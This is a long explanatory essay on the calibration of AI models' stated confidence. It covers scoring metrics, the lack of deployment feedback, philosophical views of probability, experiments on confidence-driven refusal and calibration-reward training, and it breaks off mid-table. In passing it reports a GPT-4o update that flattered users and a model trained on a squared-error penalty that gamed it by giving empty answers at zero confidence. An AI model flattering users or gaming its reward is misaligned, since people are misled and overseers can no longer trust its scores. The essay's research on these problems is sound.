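# Should an AI model's stated confidence say whether it was ever tested?

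## What a stated confidence is and how it is tested

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that answer questions by writing text one word or piece of a word at a time. If you ask an assistant how sure it is of an answer, it will usually give a figure, such as "I'm 80% sure." A model's stated confidence is the probability it gives, in figures or words, that its own answer is right. Research papers mostly call this verbalized confidence.

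A model's stated confidence resembles a weather forecaster's 80% chance of rain. Meteorologists have long scored such forecasts against the weather that followed, and one of the standard scores for language models comes from a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier in the *Monthly Weather Review*. Chatbot users usually don't know whether anyone has checked the model's stated confidence against how often its answers were right, and researchers disagree about what to do about that.

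### One answer at 80%

Suppose a gardener asks a chat model in October whether a young fig tree will survive the winter outdoors against a north-facing wall. The model answers, with 80% confidence, that it will. How would someone check the 80%?

Waiting for spring will show whether the answer was right, but not whether 80% was the right figure. If the tree lives, that is consistent with 80%, but also with 60% or 99%. If it dies, 80% may still have been right, because a good forecaster who says 80% is wrong one time in five. The figure can be checked only over many similar questions. Someone has to record the model's answer and stated confidence for each question, find out which answers were right, and count. If about four in five of the answers given at 80% were right, the figure was accurate for those questions.

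Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a test needs two things for every question: a confidence score and a judgment of whether the answer was correct. Most existing question sets already supply both, since they consist of multiple-choice questions, short factual answers, sums or programming tasks. Long free-form replies are harder to test. A page of advice on overwintering figs can be right about shelter and wrong about watering, which makes it unclear what a stated confidence of 80% refers to.

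### The number in the text and the number inside the model

Apart from any confidence it states, a model computes a probability for every token (piece of text) it might write next. Someone with access to those probabilities can calculate how probable the model's answer was as a string of text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which they call token confidence, so that a long answer does not score low merely for being long. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a token confidence of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

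Token confidence measures how likely the model was to write particular words at a given point, and it depends on the preceding text. It is not quite the probability that the answer is true, because a model can phrase one true answer in ten ways and split its probability among them. Stated confidence is just more text, and nothing forces the "80%" that a model writes to agree with the probabilities it computes as it writes. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, cite an example in which a model is told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The model correctly repeats the 70% when asked, but the probabilities from which it would draw a simulated toss do not match it.

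An early comparison suggested that a model's stated confidence can be more accurate than its token confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five chat models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. It estimated the probability of an answer by drawing ten answers to each question and taking the share of the most common one, and compared this with the probability the model stated when asked. On 1,000 trivia questions, GPT-3.5's stated figures missed its actual accuracy by about half as much as the sampled ones did. On science questions, the simplest way of asking for a probability improved on sampling by much less. Those models are long out of date, and later comparisons have had mixed results. But people using a chat assistant see only the text, so they act on stated confidence even where token confidence is more accurate.

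### A hundred answers

A model is calibrated if, at each level of confidence it states, the share of its answers that are correct matches that level. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of answers rather than of any single answer.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, stating 90% confidence in 50 of its answers and 60% in the other 50. It gets 30 of the 60% answers right, which matches its stated confidence. It gets 40 of the 90% answers right, which is only 80%, so it is overconfident on those.

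Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils this down to one number. Sort the answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by the number of answers in it:

ECE = 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.05

The best possible ECE is zero. With only two confidence levels, each gets its own band, but real models state many different figures, so the tester has to choose the bands, and that choice affects the result more than it should. Suppose the lower group had a stated confidence of 50% instead of 60%, with 30 of the 50 answers still right. With two bands, the ECE is 0.10. With all the answers in a single band, average confidence and accuracy are both 70% and the ECE is zero, because overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in the other.

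The Brier score needs no bands. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and take the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. A right answer at 90% costs 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81; at 60% the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. So:

Brier score = (40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.205

A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster scores best on average by reporting its actual probability estimate.

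The remaining measure concerns discrimination, which is how well the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. It is usually called AUROC, for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) pairs every right answer with every wrong one and defines AUROC as the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Here, 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones make 2,100 pairs. The right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one 60% in 800 pairs, the two are tied in 1,000, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 300. The AUROC is therefore (800 + 500) / 2,100, or about 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

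Now compare a model that gives the same 100 answers, with the same 70 right, and states 70% every time.

| Figures the model states | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 80% or 60% (the overconfidence corrected) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

The model that always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to doubt. Suppose the reader has time to check 50 of the 100. Checking the first model's answers at 60% catches 20 of the 30 mistakes, while the constant model leaves the reader to pick at random and catch 15 on average.

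The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell better answers from worse ones, and the middle row separates the two. Correcting the first model's overconfidence lowers its score from 0.205 to 0.200, so miscalibration had added 0.005. The gap between 0.200 and the constant model's 0.210 reflects the first model's ability to tell better answers from worse ones. The first model therefore does better than the constant one on the Brier score but worse on ECE, so a developer who publishes only one of these numbers is choosing which measure the reader will judge by.

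Some models tend to state much the same confidence whatever the question. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, drew ten responses per question from three small open models and found that stated confidence clustered at a few high values, even among wrong answers. Fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%.

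AUROC also has a limitation, because a method can score well on it without helping a reader choose between two contradictory answers to the same question. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and scored several artificial ways of assigning confidence. One was based only on the question's difficulty and gave all ten answers the same confidence, whether they were right or wrong. It still had a respectable ECE of 0.01, Brier score of 0.17 and AUROC of 0.83.

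Brier scores are harder to interpret when comparing different models, because a model that gets more answers right scores better even if the stated confidences are the same. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) works this out formally. If the constant model at 70% were right 80 times out of 100, its Brier score would improve from 0.21 to 0.17 while its ECE worsened from 0 to 0.10. Someone who read the Brier score as a measure of calibration alone would wrongly conclude that the model's calibration had improved.

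### Why a chat model seldom finds out

This arithmetic works only if someone knows which answers were right. Deployment-time feedback is information gathered while a model is in use about whether its answers proved right. Some uses produce plenty of it. For example, tests can show within seconds whether a model's code works. The fig tree example shows why ordinary chat produces almost none.

First, the outcome comes late. The gardener learns it in April, six months after the conversation, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of AI systems in working use and describe true outcomes as often delayed, costly or unavailable. They add a worse problem from medicine, where acting on a prediction can remove the evidence needed to check it. If a model flags a patient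 as high-risk and doctors step in, the bad event may never happen, and nobody learns whether the warning was correct. Likewise, if the model had said the fig would die, the gardener might have moved it into the garage and never learned whether it would have died outside.

The gardener also has no particular reason to return to the chat in April and report what happened. Judging by usage logs, people rarely report even their immediate reaction. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 professional developers at Google who regularly used a coding assistant. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions sampled from the logs of a large Chinese chat assistant.

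A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also does not record whether an answer was correct. As Nam and colleagues concede, a user may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made the model flatter its users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company lists a new training signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the likely causes, and concedes that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses. The feedback users do give is also a skewed sample. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026), which trains a model on simulated feedback, lists among its limitations that real feedback is biased towards some errors and has an unknown rate of noise.

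Finally, even when someone knows the outcome, it has to be matched with the answer. The gardener knows what happened to the tree, but the company has the October conversation with the 80% in it. Unless someone connects the two, this case can't be counted.

### Four histories behind the same figure

An "80%" on a screen looks the same whatever lies behind it. There are four possibilities worth keeping apart.

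A model's stated confidence may never have been compared with outcomes on any set of questions. Judging by what developers publish, a reader would have to assume this about most models. Hu and colleagues checked the technical reports of major releases after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no calibration metrics in any of them. The 2023 GPT-4 report was the last to include calibration curves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine model families, an overlapping list that also included Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none either, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. Neither survey covers the models of late 2026, and companies may measure calibration without publishing the results.

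Outsiders sometimes grade models on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. For *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private, and asked 15 commercial models for an answer and a probability. The questions included mental puzzles about marbles in upturned mugs and requests for a particular word in a well-known novel. Brier scores ran from 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

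Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25%. This does not necessarily mean they are badly calibrated, because the constant model above, which is perfectly calibrated and 70% accurate, also does worse, at 0.21. But no perfectly calibrated model can score above 0.25. Answers stated at confidence c, and right that often, score c × (1 − c) on average, which peaks at 0.25 when c is one half. The score of 0.367 is therefore clear evidence of bad calibration.

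*The Statistical Compass* (2026), a book on statistics, points out that a chat model's benchmark score does not estimate its performance in deployment, where users adapt to the system and change what they ask it. Calibration can also be much worse on unfamiliar material. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports on a small add-on that reads the internal state of a video-watching model and judges whether the model has seen enough to answer. Its ECE was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar material and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. Stated confidence is a different signal and may hold up better or worse on new material, but the gardener would be unwise to assume that results from questions about mugs and novels will apply to questions about figs.

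Grading the assistant on similar cases in the place where it is used comes closer to what the gardener needs. A garden center that offers the assistant to its customers could go back over several hundred of last autumn's answers, call the customers, and find out which plants lived, though how many answers it would need is a separate question. If it found that answers given with 90% confidence were right only 80% of the time, it could show 80% instead. There is no obvious way to make this correction without the phone calls, because the correction in *Have I Seen Enough?* also needed cases from the new setting with known answers.

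A check of that kind can go out of date, because the model, the customers and the winters all change. The remaining possibility is to grade the model continuously. Nirujan and colleagues describe a system for medical imaging that takes diagnoses from radiologists' reports, compares them with an AI model's predictions at several facilities, and sends disagreements to clinical staff for review. A language model extracts the diagnoses from the reports, so they may be wrong too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which deals with automated graders of AI-written code, recommends that people keep reviewing a sample of cases after launch, including cases where nothing looks wrong. Reviewing only the disagreements misses problems that the monitoring hasn't noticed. The paper also calls for a new calibration whenever the subject area, the marking scheme, the response format or the model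 changes.

Few people would defend leaving the gardener with an ungraded 80%, but they differ on the remedy. Some would calibrate the model in training by rewarding it for stating figures that match its results on questions with known answers, hoping that the habit carries over to questions about figs. Others would compute the figure from an outcome record, a stored set of past questions, answers and stated confidences, each marked right or wrong, instead of asking the model. A third group would accept a figure from either source if it comes with a provenance statement, a short note on how the figure was produced and on what cases, if any, someone has checked it. The gardener's 80% would need a note that the model made the estimate itself and that nobody has compared its estimates with what happened to the plants.

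## Does a probability that nobody has checked mean anything?

Statisticians and philosophers argued for much of the twentieth century about whether an unchecked probability like the gardener's 80% means anything, often using weather forecasters as their example. Subjectivists hold that a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something, and that it needs no track record to do so. People who hold frequency or reliability views judge a probability by how often predictions like it come true.

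### A figure to bet on

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently worked out the subjectivist view in the 1920s. Both tied a person's degree of belief to what the person would do, especially which bets they would accept. Suppose you would accept a bet that wins you 20 cents if the fig tree lives and loses you 80 cents if it dies, and would just as willingly take the other side. Then your probability that it will live is 80%. De Finetti wrote that probability does not exist, meaning that there is no fact outside the person for the figure to match.

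Subjectivists do impose one requirement, coherence, which means that your probabilities must not commit you to a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Someone who gives the tree an 80% chance of living and a 30% chance of dying is incoherent. They would pay 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it lives and 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it dies, spending $1.10 on two tickets that will together bring in exactly a dollar. Probabilities are coherent exactly when they obey the ordinary laws of probability.

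Anyone can test a model for coherence without waiting for spring, by asking it in one conversation how likely the tree is to live and in another how likely it is to die, then checking whether the answers add up to 100%. But passing would prove little, since a model that gave every plant an 80% chance of living and a 20% chance of dying would pass too.

### What a coherent forecaster must believe about itself

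A coherent forecaster has to expect to be well calibrated, an awkward result that Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). (A Bayesian treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in.) Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain every evening and learns the next day whether it rained. We then select some of the days by any rule that doesn't depend on the day's own weather, such as all the days with a forecast near 30%, or all the days that follow a wet one. The theorem says that a coherent forecaster must give probability one to the claim that, over a long enough run, the share of wet days among those selected will match the average forecast for them.

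A simpler case shows why. Each evening the forecaster names a temperature that tomorrow's high is as likely to exceed as not. The forecaster must then regard each day as a fair coin toss, and the tosses as independent, because the earlier results were already known when each new figure was chosen. Suppose the high beats the named temperature on 80 days out of 100. A coherent forecaster must have given less than a one-in-a-billion chance to the high doing so that often. Yet forecasters whose figures run a few degrees low are far more common than that.

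Dawid thought this counted against the theory of coherence, because real forecasts are seldom perfectly calibrated and no realistic forecaster is certain that theirs will be. Correcting the forecasts also conflicts with the theory. Suppose only 60% of the events a forecaster gave an 80% chance have happened. It would be sensible to say 60% the next time they arrive at 80%. But they already knew that record when they arrived at 80%, so 60% would be a second probability for the same event on the same information. Dawid calls a forecaster who recalibrates in this way incoherent.

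In a comment printed with Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but not the lesson drawn from it. The theorem is about a forecaster who has settled in advance how to respond to every possible future observation, including meteorological theories that nobody has published yet. No human being can do that. A forecaster who had done it would already have decided what to make of a long run of bad forecasts, and would have nothing left to correct. Also, a claim about the infinitely long run is compatible with any finite run of failures.

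Kadane also pointed out that coherence is a weak requirement. A person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one is coherent, and will probably be wrong within a week. *The calibration question* (1984) takes the subjectivist view further and argues that long-run frequency has no relevance to the probability of any particular event. It redefines good calibration so that every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated. That includes the odd-and-even forecaster's, so "well calibrated" no longer describes anything the gardener wants to know.

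A coherent forecaster must expect to be calibrated, and Dawid left open the possibility that some coherent way of forecasting would turn out calibrated whatever happened. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) ruled this out. Its counterexample is a climate in which it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 80%, on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and so on, with a mismatch for every possible forecast. Nobody who forecasts in that climate will be calibrated, however coherent they are.

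The theorem has a more basic limitation for a chat model, because its forecaster learns every outcome before making the next forecast. A model that answers the gardener in October does not find out in April what happened. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, studied forecasters without this feedback. They found that if a coherent forecaster treats a set of events as interchangeable, it expects to be calibrated on them only if it also regards them as independent.

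That condition is hard to meet. Suppose a nursery worker is asked about several hundred fig trees and never learns how any of them did. She thinks she may understand figs well, in which case 90% of the trees she picks will live, or only moderately, in which case 70% will, and she considers the two equally likely. Her probability for each tree is 80%, and she is coherent. But she is sure that the share of survivors will be near 90% or near 70%, and so that it will not match her 80%. She doesn't see the trees as independent, because learning how one did would change her view of her own skill, and so her probabilities for the others. Harrison's *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* (1977) makes the general point that people who are unsure of their own calibration never see any two events as independent.

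So even by the subjectivists' own mathematics, an 80% from a forecaster with no feedback and some self-doubt is an honest average over the things the forecaster doesn't know, including how good it is at forecasting. The forecaster is not predicting that four in five of its 80% claims will come true.

Dawid did not think the conflict between coherence and correction mattered for machines. His example is a medical diagnosis system tuned on one set of patients and used on others. Its makers never regarded it as infallible, so they modify or discard it when its probabilities don't match what happens to patients. Likewise, a developer who finds that a language model is right 60% of the time when it states 80% confidence can adjust its stated confidence without asking whether the model has been incoherent.

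### A figure that earns its standing

On the other side of the debate, van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, distinguishes whether any attitude was reasonable at the time from whether events vindicated it. A decision to spend the evening at the theater may be reasonable, given the reviews, and still turn out badly. A single day's weather cannot vindicate a probability, so van Fraassen proposes that calibration vindicates a probability in the way that truth vindicates a plain statement.

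This gives the gardener's 80% a meaning and a standard it can meet or fail to meet. Van Fraassen proves that a forecaster who sorts days into classes, and knows how often it rains in each class, will be perfectly calibrated if the days that come up are representative. Choosing the classes is notoriously difficult, and anyone who tries to compute confidence from past cases faces the same problem.

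Perfectly calibrated forecasts can also be nonsense, as van Fraassen shows with an example. On each of 100 days, someone forecasts a 30% chance of rain, a 50% chance of rain or snow, and a 30% chance of rain, snow or hail. The last figure is absurd, because adding hail to the list cannot make the event less likely. Suppose it never rains, snow falls on 50 days, and snow or hail falls on 60. The 200 forecasts of 30% then come true 60 times and the 100 forecasts of 50% come true 50 times, so the calibration is perfect. To expose the fault, someone has to grade each kind of question separately.

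Ramsey belongs on this side too. Besides describing belief as a disposition to act, he held that a degree of belief is reasonable if it comes from a good mental habit. Tang (2025) collects the passages in *Ramsey's Reliabilism*. One of Ramsey's examples is a person who, whenever he sees a yellow toadstool, concludes that it is unwholesome. Ramsey says the person's confidence should equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

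Ramsey's reason, as Tang reconstructs it, is that beliefs are for guiding action, and a degree of belief that matches the frequencies leads to actions that work out well over many repetitions. Say the gardener's fig tree cost $60, and a winter wrap that is certain to save it costs $15. If the tree has an 80% chance of surviving unwrapped, going without the wrap costs $12 on average, so it makes sense to skip it. But if trees that the model rates at 80% survive only 60% of the time, going without costs $24 on average. Ten gardeners who trusted the model's figure would lose about $240 worth of trees to save $150 on wraps.

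More recently, Jeff Dunn also took up Ramsey's idea in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* (2015), basing the reliability of a degree of belief on calibration. In the simplest version of this view, a degree of belief is justified if it comes from a calibrated process. Tang objects with the example of a forecaster in Bali, where it rains on, say, 70% of days. She announces a 70% chance of rain every day, in and out of the monsoon season. She is perfectly calibrated, like the model that always stated 70%, but on a day when the evidence makes rain almost certain, nobody would call her 70% forecast justified.

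Tang's own account, first published in 2016, fixes this by judging the figure against its grounds, meaning whatever the belief is based on. A confidence of 80% is justified if beliefs based on those grounds come true about 80% of the time, and if the believer has no fuller set of grounds that would give a different rate. So if the model's 80% is based on the species and the north-facing wall, it is justified if about 80% of figs against such walls survive. But if the gardener has also mentioned that the tree is in a small pot, where roots freeze sooner, and the figure doesn't account for that, it may still fail the second condition.

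### Truetemp and the thermometer

Tang stresses that Ramsey asked for a match with the frequencies but did not require anyone to know about it. Philosophers have a standard case for testing whether a match is enough, which comes from Keith Lehrer's *Theory of Knowledge* (1990). A surgeon has implanted a device in Mr. Truetemp's head without telling him. The device measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is, but he has no idea why he has such thoughts and has never checked one against a thermometer. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp does not know that it is 104 degrees, because he has no reason to think that these thoughts are correct.

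If Truetemp gave probabilities instead, and the claims he gave 80% came true four times in five, he would be calibrated without anyone knowing it. A chat model's 80% about fig trees could likewise be right as a frequency. On a strict reliability view, it would then be justified before anyone called a customer to check.

But the gardener is more like a neighbor who asks Truetemp whether to bring a coat than like Truetemp himself. The neighbor can't tell Truetemp from a man with a faulty implant. Whether or not Truetemp knows the temperature, the neighbor has no reason to rely on him until somebody checks his answers against a thermometer. This seems to me the wrong point for philosophers to dispute.

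White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, asks whether people should treat themselves as thermometers. You treat someone as a thermometer when you use their beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. If you treated yourself this way, you would be as confident in a conclusion as you had expected, before reaching it, to be reliable on such questions. For example, if you expected to be right about plants four times in five, you would be 80% sure of a conclusion about a plant.

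White uses disagreement to show an uncomfortable consequence of the rule. Suppose the model predicts that the tree will live and an experienced neighbor predicts that it will die, and each is right 80% of the time on such questions. With nothing else to go on, the two predictions cancel and the tree has an even chance of living. Neither party can favor their own prediction merely because it is theirs; they would need an independent reason to think themselves more reliable. White suggests, on probabilistic grounds, that this may be less bad than it seems. If both had predicted that the tree would live, and their errors were independent, their agreement would raise its chance of living to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%.

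Someone who applies the thermometer rule crudely also ends up like the Bali forecaster. If they are right about plants in general 80% of the time, they would be 80% sure of every verdict, however strong or weak the evidence. A better version of the rule would use reliability on similar questions with similar evidence. But both versions require an estimate of reliability, and there is nothing to base that estimate on if the model has never been graded.

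The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long held opposing views of expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that it needs two conditions to be reliable. The environment has to be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities through practice and feedback. Firefighters and neonatal nurses can meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead mostly cannot, because the environment is too irregular. They concluded that how sure a person feels is a poor guide to whether the intuition is sound.

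Overwintering figs probably meets the first condition, since cold, wind and wet roots kill trees in fairly predictable ways. The chat model falls short on the second, at least in use. Its training may have included many graded questions, but probably few about a particular tree in a particular garden. Kahneman and Klein also warned that professionals may have real expertise in some of their tasks and none in others, without noticing where that expertise ends. Similarly, a model that is well calibrated on programming and trivia could state probabilities about figs in the same tone.

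### Does a model act on its 80%?

The subjectivist reading assumes that someone who says 80% is disposed to act accordingly, an assumption we normally make about people. A language model has no money to bet, but it can sometimes choose between answering and declining. If its stated confidence has nothing to do with that choice, it is hard to see how the figure expresses a belief.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for a connection between confidence and behavior in four models, including GPT-4o. They asked each model 1,000 factual questions, and it had to choose one of four options for each. In a separate step, they showed the model its answer and asked how likely it was to be right, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain." Then they asked the questions again with a fifth option, to decline.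 GPT-4o declined 57% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 64% to 69%.

In all four models, the confidence stated in the first round helped predict which questions the model would decline in the second, even after the researchers accounted for token confidence. They had rescaled token confidence using results on another 1,000 questions. The two measures were only loosely correlated (0.3 to 0.4), and stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A subjectivist would hope to find roughly this link between stated confidence and choices, since a person's beliefs can guide their choices whether or not the beliefs are accurate.

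Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether confidence affects the decision to answer, using the open model Gemma 3 27B. They measured the difference in internal activity between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and added or subtracted it while the model was answering. The model declined to answer 66.5% of the time when pushed towards low confidence, and 7% when pushed towards high confidence. The experiment changed an internal state identified from token confidence, so it does not show that writing "80%" has any effect. More likely, the written figure and the decision both depend on that state.

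In the test most like a bet, the researchers told the models to answer only if they were more than some percentage sure, and varied that threshold from 0 to 100%. A subjectivist's ideal bettor with 80% confidence would answer whenever the threshold was below 80%. GPT-4o, at a token confidence of 80%, declined half the time when the threshold was only about 46%. Kumaran and colleagues take this to mean that the model treats wrong answers as worse than unnecessary refusals. That interpretation is reasonable, but if it is right, nobody can infer the model's degree of belief from its choices without also knowing how much worse it considers a wrong answer, and the same is true of people.

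The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. With the instructions that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the bar reached 80. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma decline every question when the bar was 100. They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it declined so rarely in the earlier round. If a disposition to bet depends on how the offer is phrased, it is much less robust than the one Ramsey and de Finetti had in mind. The experiments also covered only older models answering in a single step, not models that reason at length before they reply. For the models tested, the subjectivist reading fits in part, because the stated figure is loosely connected to something that guides the model's choices.

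### Have models only learned how people talk?

A more dismissive view is that a stated confidence imitates human speech. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that a language model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. They cite earlier findings that stated confidence tends to be too high and gets less accurate on unfamiliar material, but they don't test the claim themselves. All three work at a company, Duo Dimensio, and the paper argues for a different kind of model, trained directly on numerical records.

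Kumaran and colleagues' results count against the claim that stated confidence is pure imitation. If it were, it should depend on the topic and phrasing of the question, as human talk does, and be unrelated to anything going on in the model as it chooses an answer. But stated confidence still predicted whether the model would decline to answer after they controlled for each question's difficulty, subject and wording. In Gemma, internal activity just before the model answered, and before anyone had asked about confidence, accounted for 39% of the variation in the stated figure. Activity at the end of the question, before the model had read the four options, accounted for almost none. So the figure reflects how the model handled the options as well as what the question was about.

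Other evidence favors the skeptics. Wang and colleagues found that confidence values clustered at the high end, as one might expect from a system that has learned to sound sure. Gemma's internal activity poorly predicted whether its answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the choice to decline comes from the model's confidence and not from any privileged access to the truth.

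The first half of the claim, that models have learned only how people talk, therefore looks false, at least for the models in these experiments. The second half, that they haven't learned how often they are right, is harder to dismiss, because text that people wrote before a model existed cannot show how often that model's answers are correct. To match its stated probabilities to its own results, the model needs information from another source, such as training in which someone grades its answers.

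### Where the views meet

An unchecked 80% has a meaning on all of these views. For a subjectivist, it expresses a state of belief, or in a model's case something that partly resembles one. On a reliability view, it either matches the actual frequencies or doesn't, even if nobody has checked.

They also give the gardener similar advice. A subjectivist gardener starts with her own probability and treats the model's answer as evidence. Suppose she gave the tree a 60% chance of living before she asked. How much an answer of "80%" should change her probability depends on how often the model gives that answer for trees that live and for trees that die. If it gives that answer for 40% of the trees that live and 10% of those that die, her probability should rise to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.04), or about 86%. If the rate is 40% for both, she has learned nothing and should stay at 60%.

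The right response also depends on what the listener already believes. In a colder town, where a gardener starts from 30%, the more informative model's "80%" should bring her to only 63%. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* makes the related suggestion that an expert's calibration cannot usefully be defined without reference to the person who has to decide. But both gardeners need the same two rates, which the model's 80% does not supply. They have to guess these rates unless someone counts how the trees turned out.

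## The case for calibrating the model in training

A model that gives advice on getting a fig tree through the winter won't be told in April whether the tree lived. But a developer can give the model thousands of questions with known answers, grade its replies, and adjust it until its stated confidence matches the results. Supporters point out that this grading is also feedback, and that a skill learned from it can last after the feedback stops. A doctor may train on a hospital ward, where she sees what becomes of her patients, and later move to an emergency department, where she never hears what happened to most of them. Her estimates there still deserve more trust than those of someone who has never followed up a patient.

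A model can also get far more practice than a doctor. In the best-known experiment of this kind, a small model answered 20,000 questions 32 times each, and a program graded all 640,000 answers and the confidence the model stated for each. A weather forecaster who issued ten probabilities a day would need about 175 years to match that.

If the model is calibrated in training, the garden center doesn't have to call its customers, and nobody has to decide which past cases resemble the new one. The model can also consider details that a record of past answers may not capture, such as the small pot. These advantages depend on whether a model calibrated on graded questions stays calibrated on others.

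### From asking to training

Early researchers mostly tried to find out what confidence a model already had. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether a proposed answer was true or false, and used the probability the model gave to "true" as its confidence. That same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to write a confidence figure, using its accuracy on similar questions as the target. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that chat models could give fairly good confidence figures when asked.

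Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, made the problem harder. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question many times, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lucky guess then scores as high as a sound answer, and "I don't know" scores no higher than a mistake. A model with a 5% chance of being right therefore gets a higher average score by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know, and claiming to be certain doesn't lower that score.

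### A reward that peaks at the honest figure

Damani and colleagues propose a remedy called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is correctness (1 or 0) minus the squared error of q. A right answer therefore scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q². At 95% confidence, a right answer scores almost 1 and a wrong one about −0.90. At 70%, the scores are 0.91 and −0.49.

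Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is then:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × (−q²) = p² − (q − p)²

The model's choice of q affects only the last term, which penalizes q for being above or below p. When q equals p, the penalty is zero and the expected reward is p². If p is 0.7, a model that honestly states 70% gets an average reward of 0.49. Stating either 95% or 45% lowers the average to 0.49 − 0.0625, or about 0.43.

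The same formula favors the answer most likely to be right. If one candidate answer has a 70% chance of being right and another 40%, stating those probabilities as confidence yields an average reward of 0.49 for the first and 0.16 for the second. This depends on the reward for correctness. With the squared-error penalty alone, an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stated with 70% confidence, would average −0.21, while an answer certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would score 0. When Damani and colleagues used only this penalty to train a model that already answered questions well, the model soon produced only empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it an accuracy of zero and a perfect Brier score.

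### What RLCR achieved

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues edited the 20,000 training questions so that a third came with both necessary paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither, always mixed with irrelevant ones. The model could therefore answer many questions only from memory or by guessing. For each question, it wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence.

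They compared the result with the untrained model, a model trained only for correctness, and the correctness-trained model plus a separate classifier. The classifier was a full-sized model trained to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. They tested all four on HotpotQA and on six sets of trivia, science, mathematics and common-sense questions unlike those used in training. Other researchers train such classifiers on the graded answers of many models.

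| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
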